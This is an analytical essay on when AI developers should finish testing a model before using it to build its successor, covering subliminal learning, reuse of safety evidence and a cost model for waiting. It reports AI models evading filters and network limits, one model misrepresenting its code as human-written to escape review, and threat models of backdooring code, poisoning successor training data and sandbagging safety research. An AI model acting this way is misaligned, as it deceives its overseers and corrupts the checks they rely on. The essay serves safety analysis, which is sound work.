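# Testing one AI model before building or releasing the next

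## How model generations overlap

Companies develop large language models in generations. A company trains a model, tests it, deploys it and trains another, and it usually starts on the next model while still testing the current one. The successor is the next model the company trains, whether from scratch or by training the same base model further. Engineers use the term concurrency for producing, using or building on a design while still testing it.

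Working on several model generations at once saves time, but it causes problems when tests find a fault in something that other work already depends on. AI companies began to argue publicly about these problems in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed pretraining its next model and set a 14-day wait before a new model may help build more capable ones. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed shared limits that no developer would cross until it had shown adequate safeguards. How much such a pause helps depends on when it happens in a model's life and how much of the later work the developer could undo.

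### From pretraining to release

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict text and other data. Everything it learns is stored in a very large file of numbers called weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists the data used in one such run: text from the public web, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. (A system card is the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes with its release.) Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, but Fable 5 is the public version and has extra filters on subjects such as cyberattacks and biology, while Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners.

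Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. An important part of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and is rewarded for completing them. Anthropic also uses post-training to align the model's behaviour with a document of values that it calls Claude's constitution.

A developer can start testing a model before training ends by saving a copy partway through, called a checkpoint, and testing it while training continues. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, says the company usually tests several checkpoints, then bases its decision on the version it plans to release and the trend leading up to it. Testing a checkpoint can give early warning, but it cannot replace testing the finished model, because further training changes the model. In Mythos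 5, for example, Anthropic found that awareness of being graded grew during training, so an early test would have shown less of it than the finished model had.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company that made a model uses it for real work. This is partly a test. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5, it caught occasional attempts by the model to get around safety filters or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. A model can also begin to contribute to its successor at this stage. Anthropic's examples of internal use for Mythos 5 include translating prompts for safety evaluations and hardening a system that runs evaluations of AI agents. In the same document, Anthropic reports failures, including one case in which the model tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review.

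External deployment, or release, makes the model available to customers or the public, and it often happens in steps. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to a small group of cyber defenders and operators of critical software. It opened a model of that class to everyone only in June, with Fable 5. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, described internal safety evaluations and external adversarial testing before the launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) adds that the company expected its filters to block fewer harmless requests as testing continued after the launch. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine say when or how often to evaluate, typically during training, before deployment and after it.

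### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence now keeps most groups from developing novel chemical or biological weapons. Testers may use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, since refusals would hide the ability they want to measure. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

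An alignment evaluation tests what a model tends to do, such as deceiving users or exceeding its instructions. The evidence comes from automated audits that score behaviour across many situations, logs of internal use, reviews of training data, and analysis of the model's internal workings. This evidence is hard to collect because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Safeguard tests check the protections around a model. In Fable 5 these are mainly classifiers, separate AI systems that spot risky requests and pass them to an older, weaker model. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the classifiers on almost any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of attempts, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief first session.

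These results affect the next model differently. A developer can retune a classifier after release without changing the model's weights. Anthropic did so, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. A bad alignment result concerns the weights, so repairing it may take more training. If the successor is already halfway through a training run with the same data and methods, the developer has to repair both models.

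### What counts as production

Each aircraft takes metal, labour and months to build, so a manufacturer that starts production early and then finds a design flaw must repair every one it has built. A language model developer only has to copy a file, and it can replace a faulty version for all its customers at once. Running the copies takes expensive chips, but the developer can use those chips for other work the next day. The number of copies in use is therefore a poor measure of how deeply a developer has committed itself, and four decisions matter more.

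One is the start of a large training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, has found that the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, because algorithms and chips keep improving, and beyond a certain length a run would produce a worse model than a shorter run that began later. A developer can halt a run on any day and keep the last checkpoint. It can't recover the computing time it has used, but it has not yet released the model.

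The company can easily let the model do research on its successor, but undoing that work is difficult. Although the company can withdraw the model in minutes, the code, data and experimental results it produced remain in other people's work, and someone has to find them before anyone can redo them. For example, an error in Mythos 5's work on safety evaluations could end up in the tests that later models have to pass.

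A developer can partly reverse a release by cutting off access. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the launch and later restored it. The details come from less authoritative sources. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, the suspension began on 12 June, three days after the launch, and followed a US export-control directive. According to a newsletter, roo (2026), it lasted 19 days and the order stemmed from a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. Cutting off access stops new use, but users keep the answers they have already received, and a competitor can train its own model on a large enough collection of them, a practice known as distillation.

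Publishing a model's weights is the one commitment a developer cannot reverse. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Filters outside the weights, like those that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, would not apply to someone running the model on their own machines. Most developers try to prevent any unauthorised copying. METR found measures against the theft of weights in eleven of the twelve policies.

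### Three rules for ordering the work

A developer could wait to start any work on a successor until it has evaluated the current model. The successor would then not depend on an untested model, but researchers and chips would sit idle or do something else during the evaluation. The developer would also have to define when evaluation ends, which is not obvious for models whose testing continues after release.

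Under gated overlap, the developer keeps working on the successor but holds off on named commitments until it has produced specified evidence and someone with authority has accepted it. Each such checkpoint is a gate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, sets gates according to the level of a model's dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches the "High" level needs security controls during development, and OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level the gate comes earlier, because OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model.

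The third rule is free overlap with later correction. Each commitment goes ahead on schedule, and the developer repairs what the tests find. This is safer when repairs are quick and the first version errs on the side of caution. Anthropic did roughly this with Fable 5's filters, launching them stricter than it wanted and loosening them afterwards. A developer can't rely on later correction once it has published a model's weights.

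Most published policies are closest to gated overlap. METR counted nine policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development, but its December 2025 count covers a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. These conditions mostly apply to the model that shows the dangerous capability. OpenAI's rule, for instance, restricts a model that reaches "Critical", and the passages METR quotes don't require a developer to wait for the current model's results before starting its successor. A developer can therefore meet all such conditions while training two generations at once.

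### The releases of 2026

Anthropic's releases show how little time now passes between models. The gaps would be even shorter if the table included its smaller Sonnet and Haiku models. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 is dated 30 June.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Days since the model above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 45 |
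| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 48 |

Anthropic publishes a system card with each release. The cards for Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 give the dates used here, as does Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) confirms that Fable 5.1 was on general sale on 1 September. The last two dates come from press reports. Reuters reported the launch of Opus 5.5 in September in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* gives the date for Fable 5.2, and Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* gives the same day.

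The gaps average 33 days. Opus and Fable are separate product lines, and Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, so the Fable line alone is a fairer measure of how quickly the most capable models follow one another. Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came 69 days after that. Even those intervals are short compared with a training run. If the trend in run length reaches its limit of about nine months in 2027, which is Epoch AI's central estimate, a leading run in mid-2026 would have taken about six months. That industry trend has wide error bars, and Anthropic's own runs may differ. Still, models released this close together were probably either in training at the same time or built by further training on a shared base.

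Opus 5's training data run to May 2026, and Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, so the company was gathering material for Opus 5 before it had published its evaluation of Fable 5. Anthropic therefore did not develop the two models in strict sequence, though these dates don't show when the main training run for Opus 5 began.

Evaluations of new models also rely on evaluations of earlier ones. In July Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low, partly because it had given Fable 5 the same rating and saw nothing newly concerning in Opus 5. On 1 September Anthropic raised its assessment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. By then Opus 5 had been on sale for more than five weeks, and Fable 5.1 came out the same day. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, worries that judging each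 model by its difference from the last can let developers keep relying on an old argument after it has stopped being credible, though he concedes that they have little choice when releases are so frequent.

Mowshowitz also points to another model that Anthropic had internally before it released Fable 5.2 to the public. The system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 includes capability scores for an unnamed "internal model". He thinks this is the system that METR had called Model 4 in a report a few days earlier, and he links it to METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development by about 1.9 times. He considers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 a variant of Model 3. METR had also tested an early version of Model 3, which was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

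## What one model passes on to its successor

Anthropic's staff use its unreleased models to build later ones. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. At that pace, testers may still be looking for faults in one model while the company uses it to help train the next.

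A fault that tests of the current model missed can reach its successor if the two share weights, if the successor trains on data the current model wrote, if the current model grades the successor's work during training, or if the current model helped with the code and experiments used to develop the successor. Tests of the successor are more likely to reveal the fault if it arrived by some of these routes than by others.

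### Shared weights

A developer can train N+1 from N's weights or from the base model N came from, which is the model at the end of pretraining. N+1 then starts with everything in those weights, including false beliefs and bad habits, and further training changes only some of it. How hard a fault is to fix depends on which training stage introduced it. If it came from the RL stage, the developer can go back to the base model and repeat that stage. If it came from pretraining, every model built on that base starts with it, and later training may hide the fault without removing it. OpenAI faces this question about the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it shelved.

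The fault is in N+1 itself, so testers can in principle find it there. But a test that missed it in N will probably miss it again, and comparing the two models would show no change. Rerunning the old tests therefore adds little, and the developer needs new ones.

### Training data that N wrote

A developer can also train N+1 on text, code or worked answers that N produced. The technology site SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's researchers use Model 2 to generate training data. Its source is Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one of the company's periodic assessments of the dangers of its own models. Some faults are easy to see in such data. If N writes insecure code, N+1 may learn to write it too, but a reviewer can catch the problem by reading the code.

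In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a less visible kind of inheritance, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method. They instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers, which contained no reference to cats. Afterwards, the student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal and made cat puns. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also produced it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights.

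The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model, but the experimenters did not find it between models that had started from different random weights. Algebra suggests why. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For small changes, the teacher's output on an input x differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) measures how the output responds to each weight. A training step that shrinks the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The dot product of that step with Δ is proportional to |J(x)Δ|², which is never negative. So the step moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, neither towards nor away from it, whatever x is about. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the same change Δ need not have the same effect in the student.

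If subliminal learning required a shared base, developers could guard against it by training N+1 from scratch or taking its data from an unrelated model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether a shared base is necessary, using small open models. They fine-tuned teachers to favour an animal, had them write number sequences, filtered the sequences and trained students on them. They also trained control students on numbers from a model with no such preference. Their main models were versions of Pythia-160M that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both.

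| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The rise is in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. The medians overstate the typical effect because they leave out every run that failed to beat all the controls. But in every row, students beat all the controls far more often than chance would predict, and one student that shared neither starting weights nor data order with its teacher gained 61.1 points. In OLMo, another family of open models, the median was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 when both starting weights and pretraining data differed. A new base model therefore greatly weakens the effect, at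 least in this kind of test, but doesn't rule it out. Tang and colleagues also cite two 2026 papers in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text.

Other researchers disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must share starting weights, because the student needs the same internal structures to trace a pattern in the numbers back to the bias behind it. The Pythia results count against a strict version of that claim, though the small effects between different models fit a looser one. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute by training a small set of added weights and keeping the original ones fixed. But Tang and colleagues found the effect in Pythia-160M when they trained all the weights.

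Tests of animal preferences in a 160-million-parameter model are limited evidence about dangerous behaviour in a leading one. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, which a developer would notice. However, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) passed from teacher to student in the same way. The paper also points out that the teachers in the preference studies all liked the thing in question, so a student may have learned only to mention owls, for example, rather than to like them.

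Reading the training data is a poor defence. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. A reviewer would see only ordinary random numbers, but the Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the original effect, and the OLMo students 5–36%. Cloud and colleagues sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano by shuffling the numbers across responses, so the order of the numbers seems to matter more in that model.

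Testing the student works better if the testers test for the right trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students can shift towards traits related to the teacher's, which a test for the teacher's own trait can miss. For testers who don't know which trait to look for, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* offers a method that identifies the acquired trait from the change in the student's weights, without the training data.

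Even if a developer trains a copy of N on N's data and sees no effect, the same data might affect N+1. In Pythia-160M, teachers made from the checkpoint at 85,000 training steps passed on a stronger preference to later checkpoints than to that checkpoint itself.

### N as grader

In the RL stage, a developer can have N score N+1's attempts or train a separate reward model on N's judgements. N's standards then shape N+1 even if none of N's writing enters the training data. If N gives a high score to an answer containing a false claim that code was tested, N+1 learns to make such claims.

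In a second experiment that comes close to this, Tang and colleagues had the student write the text and the teacher supply its own probabilities for each next token (a word or word fragment). Training then moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The animal preference transferred to the student in all four Pythia conditions, with no consistent advantage for pairs that shared a base model. It also transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, some of them much larger than Pythia-160M. Training repeatedly on a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the effect of training on 20,000.

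A grader in RL usually gives one score for a whole attempt, while this teacher gave a probability for each of about 50,000 tokens at every position. A single score should therefore pass on far less. Part of the effect was also easier to explain than the results of the number experiments. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the training signal eliminated most of the effect, though some remained when teacher and student came from the same model.

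A teacher's own preference did not reliably predict what it passed on, which is a problem for anyone who relies on tests of N. The experimenters gave these teachers a preference by training them on invented documents about a favourite animal. When they rewrote the statements of preference in the first person, the teacher's preference grew stronger but the student acquired less of it. Moving the statements from the end of each document to the start left the teacher's preference about as strong but substantially reduced what the student learned. Two models with the same evaluation score could therefore have quite different effects as graders.

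If N grades both the training and the evaluation of N+1, the evaluation can miss faults in N's grading, because N will tend to approve the behaviour it rewarded in training. Human markers, or tasks with answers that a program can check, don't have that problem.

### Code and experiments

N can also write the code that trains N+1 and run the experiments that decide how to train it. Capability tests will usually expose a bug that makes N+1 worse at its tasks, but not one that switches off a filter on dangerous training data, since N+1 may score just as well or better without the filter. An error in the evaluation code is worse, because it can hide other faults and make N+1 look safe. If N's experiments lead the developer to choose the worse of two training methods, the developer may never find out.

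Those examples are accidental, but Anthropic's August Risk Report also considers deliberate harm. It lists eight routes to catastrophe from a misaligned model. In one, the model could put backdoors in code to help future misaligned models, and in another it could poison the training data for future models. In two more, it could sabotage safety research outright or deliberately do it badly without being noticed, which is called sandbagging. Anthropic concedes that sandbagging is hard to detect. The company reviews a new model before staff may use it internally, but faults that the review misses can still get through.

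This route matters more when models do more of the work. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes the vaguer "large majority" from the August Risk Report. In September, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate this, so a faulty grader could have distorted the measurement as well as the training.

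Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Code is only part of research, so estimating the increase in research output from this figure requires assumptions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic, if each line of code is as good as before. Others at METR disagree with him. Claude checked his mathematics, but no second person did.

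The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. The main result, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement was "around twice", though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, with significant uncertainty.

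The estimate varies with the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known site, reports that other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's own estimate in the system card for Mythos 5.2 was close to METR's. thezvi gives it as 1.88, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28.

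Staff's own estimates are much higher. According to The Indian Express, those with access to the strongest internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive with AI as without it. If that were accurate, other parts of the work would have to be severely slowing progress, and it seems more likely that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In a May review of Anthropic's earlier staff survey, METR (2026) had already warned that such answers are hard to calibrate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

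Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping competitors go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public Risk Report in August had understated the acceleration. The public version said AI was speeding up research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible.

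METR heard that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people rather than working alone, so in most cases a person can still catch a fault before it reaches N+1. That protection weakens as each person has more AI-written code to review. Correcting a fault later also gets harder, because a year of development now contains perhaps two years' worth of decisions that someone might have to revisit.

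### Safety evidence from earlier models

Developers also reuse their conclusions about N when they judge N+1. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) and its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview both have a section headed "Experience with prior models". In the August Risk Report, that section became Claim 3.1, part of the argument that Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that showed up across many situations without Anthropic noticing.

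The argument goes as follows. Anthropic trained its earlier, less capable models in similar ways to its new ones, so their behaviour is a guide to that of the new ones. Those earlier models could not easily have hidden severe misalignment, and Anthropic saw none, so the new models are unlikely to have it either.

It is reasonable to treat clean test results from earlier models as evidence about the next one, but a long list of them is weaker evidence than it looks. The similar training that makes the earlier models relevant also makes the testers' mistakes repeat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of severe misalignment and that the tests would catch it 80% of the time. One clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If two more models also pass, and the tests of each are independent, the chance that all three have the fault and escaped detection drops below 0.1%.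 But if the later models inherited any fault from the first and testers used the same methods each time, they would miss again whatever they missed once, and the figure would stay at about 2% however many models passed.

Claim 3.1 also requires the evaluations of the earlier models to be finished. These include evidence from real use as well as tests before release, and that evidence arrives over months and can change the verdict. In August the earlier models had been in use for some time, so Anthropic had fairly strong support for the claim. For Model 3, however, the earlier models include Mythos 5 and Model 2, whose record was still incomplete. When Anthropic published the August report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute. The company also had no plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees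 AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so no outside customers would find problems that its own tests had missed.

A jump in capability weakens the argument more. An earlier model may have behaved well because it lacked the skill to do anything worse, or shown its faults because it could not hide them. A stronger model may be able to do worse and to hide it. In the invented example, suppose the earlier results no longer apply and the tests catch misalignment in the new model only 40% of the time. After one clean result, the chance that the new model is misaligned is then about 6% rather than 2%.

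Anthropic judged in August that Model 2 was only slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2, in November, was a larger step. METR called an early version "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers, as thezvi reports. Anthropic said the same version solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks that each represent about a month of academic work. It acknowledged that Mythos 5.2 was better at acting covertly and that this weakened parts of its case, including its confidence that its alignment tests would find a problem. Anthropic kept its conclusion, arguing that the case had more support than it needed.

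Some of that support doesn't depend on earlier models' good behaviour. Anthropic has deliberately trained models to be misaligned and reports that their bad behaviour would have been easy to detect. This is direct evidence about how well the tests work, although a planted fault may be easier to find than an accidental one. Anthropic said it had become less confident in this evidence after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A developer can repeat the experiment as models grow more capable, but each repeat has to use the new model, so it can't start until that model exists.

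## When waiting costs less than overlap

Waiting for a test result is worthwhile if the result might change what the developer does next and acting on it late would be worse than waiting. Suppose a company that is still testing a model could start using it to build the successor today or wait until the tests finish. The comparison depends on six quantities, shown here with invented values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
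|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the model has a serious fault | 10% |
| s | Chance that the remaining tests find the fault, if there is one | 50% |
| R₁ − R₀ | Extra rework if the company went ahead (R₁) rather than waited (R₀) | $400 million |
| L | Harm to others if the fault acts before the tests find it | zero or $3 billion |
| c | Cost to the company of a week's wait | $20 million |
| T | Length of the wait in weeks | 6 |

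If the model has no serious fault, the wait gains nothing. It also gains nothing if the tests miss the fault, because the company then goes ahead anyway, only later. Waiting helps only if there is a fault and the tests find it, which has a probability of q × s. In that case a company that waited pays R₀ to fix the model. A company that went ahead pays R₁, because it must also repair whatever it has built on the model, as the US military had to do with F-35 fighters it bought before it had finished testing them. Other people may also have suffered the harm L. The wait itself costs c × T whatever the tests find, so waiting pays when

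q × s × (R₁ − R₀ + L) > c × T

In the example, waiting six weeks costs $120 million. There is a 5% chance that the fault exists and the tests find it, so waiting saves the company an average of 5% of $400 million, or $20 million. If the fault would harm nobody else, overlap is better by $100 million. If it would also do $3 billion of harm to others, waiting saves 5% of $3.4 billion, or $170 million, and is better by $50 million. The two choices break even when L, the average harm to others, is $2 billion. That average could come from an unlikely disaster, such as a 1% chance of $200 billion in damage.

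### Who pays for the wait

A company that counts only its own costs would go ahead whether L was zero or $3 billion. Better tests wouldn't change that, since even perfect ones would save it only $40 million. The company would wait if it expected to pay at least two-thirds of the $3 billion itself, for example through lawsuits and lost customers.

The cost of a week's delay also differs between the company and everyone else. Some of the revenue the company loses goes to its rivals, so the economy as a whole doesn't lose it. But customers go without a model that might have been worth more to them than its price.

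It is hard to estimate c for a real developer. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, the pretraining delay at Anthropic will last at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The company listed the delay among its business risks and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. The post also cites a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. None of this gives a price per week of delay. Anthropic's share price rose on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, but index funds also had to buy the stock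 that day.

A delay may shrink a company's lead less than it seems to if rivals learn from the company's releases, because holding back a release gives them less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the American developers.

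### How much the tests can find

Weak tests make waiting less valuable. With L at $3 billion, halving s to 25% cuts the saving to $85 million, which is less than the wait costs. Waiting saves money overall only if the tests have at least a 35% chance of finding the fault.

A developer with poor tests could therefore be right that waiting for them has little value. But a clean result from those tests would be weak evidence that the model is safe. The inequality only helps a developer choose when to go ahead. A developer that finds the remaining risk too high needs better tests or a different plan. In the example, raising s from 50% to 80% would be worth about $100 million, nearly all of it to people outside the company.

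The length of the wait matters too, because tests usually find less with each further week. With L at $3 billion, each percentage point added to s is worth $3.4 million, so a week that costs $20 million has to add about six points. If the tests add eight points every week, waiting all six weeks is worthwhile. If they add 40 points in the first two weeks and only ten in the next four, the company should wait two weeks and run the remaining tests alongside the new work. Compared with not waiting, the two-week wait leaves the company and everyone else $96 million better off, while the full six weeks would leave them $50 million better off.

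### What manufacturers learned about overlap

Manufacturers have long faced a similar choice. *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development* gives the example of a company that can save time by making a mould from an unfinished design, but may have to remake the mould if the design changes. In *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997) studied when such overlap makes sense, whereas a common recommendation was to overlap tasks as much as possible. They applied their answer to electronic pagers and car doors.

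Their framework depends on how quickly the results of the earlier task settle and how much rework a change causes in the later one. Overlap works best when the results settle quickly and changes cause little rework. *Strategies for overlapping dependent design activities* (Bogus, Molenaar and Diekmann, 2006) summarises the recommendations for each combination.

| Earlier results settle | Later task tolerates change | Recommendation |
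|---|---|---|
| Quickly | Well | Start from preliminary results and finalise some of them early |
| Slowly | Well | Start from preliminary results and revise the later work |
| Quickly | Badly | Finalise the earlier results early, then build on them |
| Slowly | Badly | Split the tasks into smaller ones, if possible, and reconsider |

Loch and Terwiesch (1998), in *Communication and Uncertainty in Concurrent Engineering*, modelled the same problem mathematically. In their model, the best amount of overlap shrinks when design changes come more often or do more damage to the later task. It can grow or shrink when the design settles faster. One likely reason is that early results become reliable sooner, which favours starting early, but a short wait also removes most of the uncertainty, which favours waiting. Terwiesch and Loch (1999), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development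 Activities*, examined 140 completed electronics projects and concluded that overlap saves more time in projects that can resolve uncertainty early.

Loch and Terwiesch's model minimizes time to market by balancing the time gained from overlap against the time lost to rework. It has no equivalent of L, so its optimal overlap can be good for the company but bad for others.

*Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering* (Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer, 2002) follows engineers at a German carmaker designing a climate control system. Terwiesch spent four months on site. The project manager described a "10x-rule", under which the same change cost ten times as much in each successive phase of development. Waiting was expensive too, because engineers without enough information ran out of work. In one case they avoided both costs by preparing two layouts for the front of the car, one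 with an optional component and one without, while management decided whether to include it. An AI developer could similarly prepare two sets of training data, one with text written by the current model and one without, and choose between them when tests of that model finish.

The carmaker had more trouble with a new type of air intake. Its engineers thought only the shape of the engine would affect their design, but other factors kept emerging, and they had to deal with 18 formal changes. Terwiesch and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty, in which engineers know what they need to measure but don't yet know the values. They suggest that when people don't even know which factors matter, it may be better to finish the earlier task before starting the later one.

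### Which parts of model training suit overlap

An AI developer's earlier task is testing the current model, and the later one is working on its successor. Capability scores settle fairly quickly because testers can follow them from checkpoint to checkpoint. Judgements about alignment take longer to settle, as Anthropic showed when it changed its mind after releasing Opus 5.

Some of the later work is also easier to change than the rest. Retuning a classifier or repeating an RL stage is fairly easy. A pretraining run that uses none of the current model's writing or code isn't affected much by that model's faults. Research that the current model has done is hard to change. Bogus and colleagues consider a design sensitive when engineers can't isolate a change to one part of it, and code and results that other people have already built on have the same problem.

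Developers should therefore avoid using a model to write training data, grade its successor or carry out research while its alignment tests are still producing unexpected results. Starting the model on tasks whose results a program can check, and holding back other uses until more evidence is available, would reduce the risk.

Testers also don't have a complete list of the ways a model can go wrong, so alignment is more like the air intake than an ordinary measurement. That is a reason to let the tests finish, but alignment testing has no natural end, so the developer still has to decide when another week of testing will probably find too little to justify the delay.

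This analysis offers only limited support for delaying pretraining, because a model does little harm before anyone can use it and the developer can halt the run. Anthropic delayed for a different reason. Amodei said the company wanted to improve its safeguards first, and Global News reports that it moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Such repairs can make the next model less likely to have a fault, or make its weights harder to steal. The inequality includes only the value of test results, so the value of these repairs must be added to the left-hand side.

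### Harm that lasts and faults that spread

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can limit the harm by withdrawing the model once the tests find a fault. A fault that does $500 million of damage a week would do $3 billion over six weeks of testing, which is the figure in the example. If the developer has published the weights, the damage can continue after the tests finish. Over two years it would reach $52 billion, and a six-week wait would be worthwhile even if the tests had only a 3% chance of finding the fault.

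A developer that waits to publish a model can still use test results that arrive after six weeks, but they come too late if it has already published. An irreversible step can therefore justify a much longer wait than a reversible one, even when the tests are weak.

Harm such as mass death is also hard to assign a value to, and a small error in its estimated probability could change the answer. A developer can instead set a risk limit that applies no matter how much time exceeding it would save. OpenAI's "Critical" level works partly this way.

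The example also assumes that only one successor inherits the fault. At the pace Anthropic trained Models 2, 3 and 4, it could train two more models before it had three months of evidence about one. Suppose the tests take 12 weeks and the developer builds two successors in that time. Waiting would then cost $240 million. Without counting harm to others, it would pay off only if the extra rework cost more than $4.8 billion.

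If each successor cost $400 million to repair, the total would be $800 million and the company would still prefer overlap. If the second repair cost ten times as much as the first, the total would be $4.4 billion, almost enough to make waiting the better financial choice for the company. The carmaker's 10x-rule described phases of one car's development, and there is no evidence that it applies to generations of AI models. Some faults may also weaken as they pass between models, as animal preferences did between Pythia models with different starting weights. But a fault in the evaluation code would lower s for every later model that the developer tested with that code.

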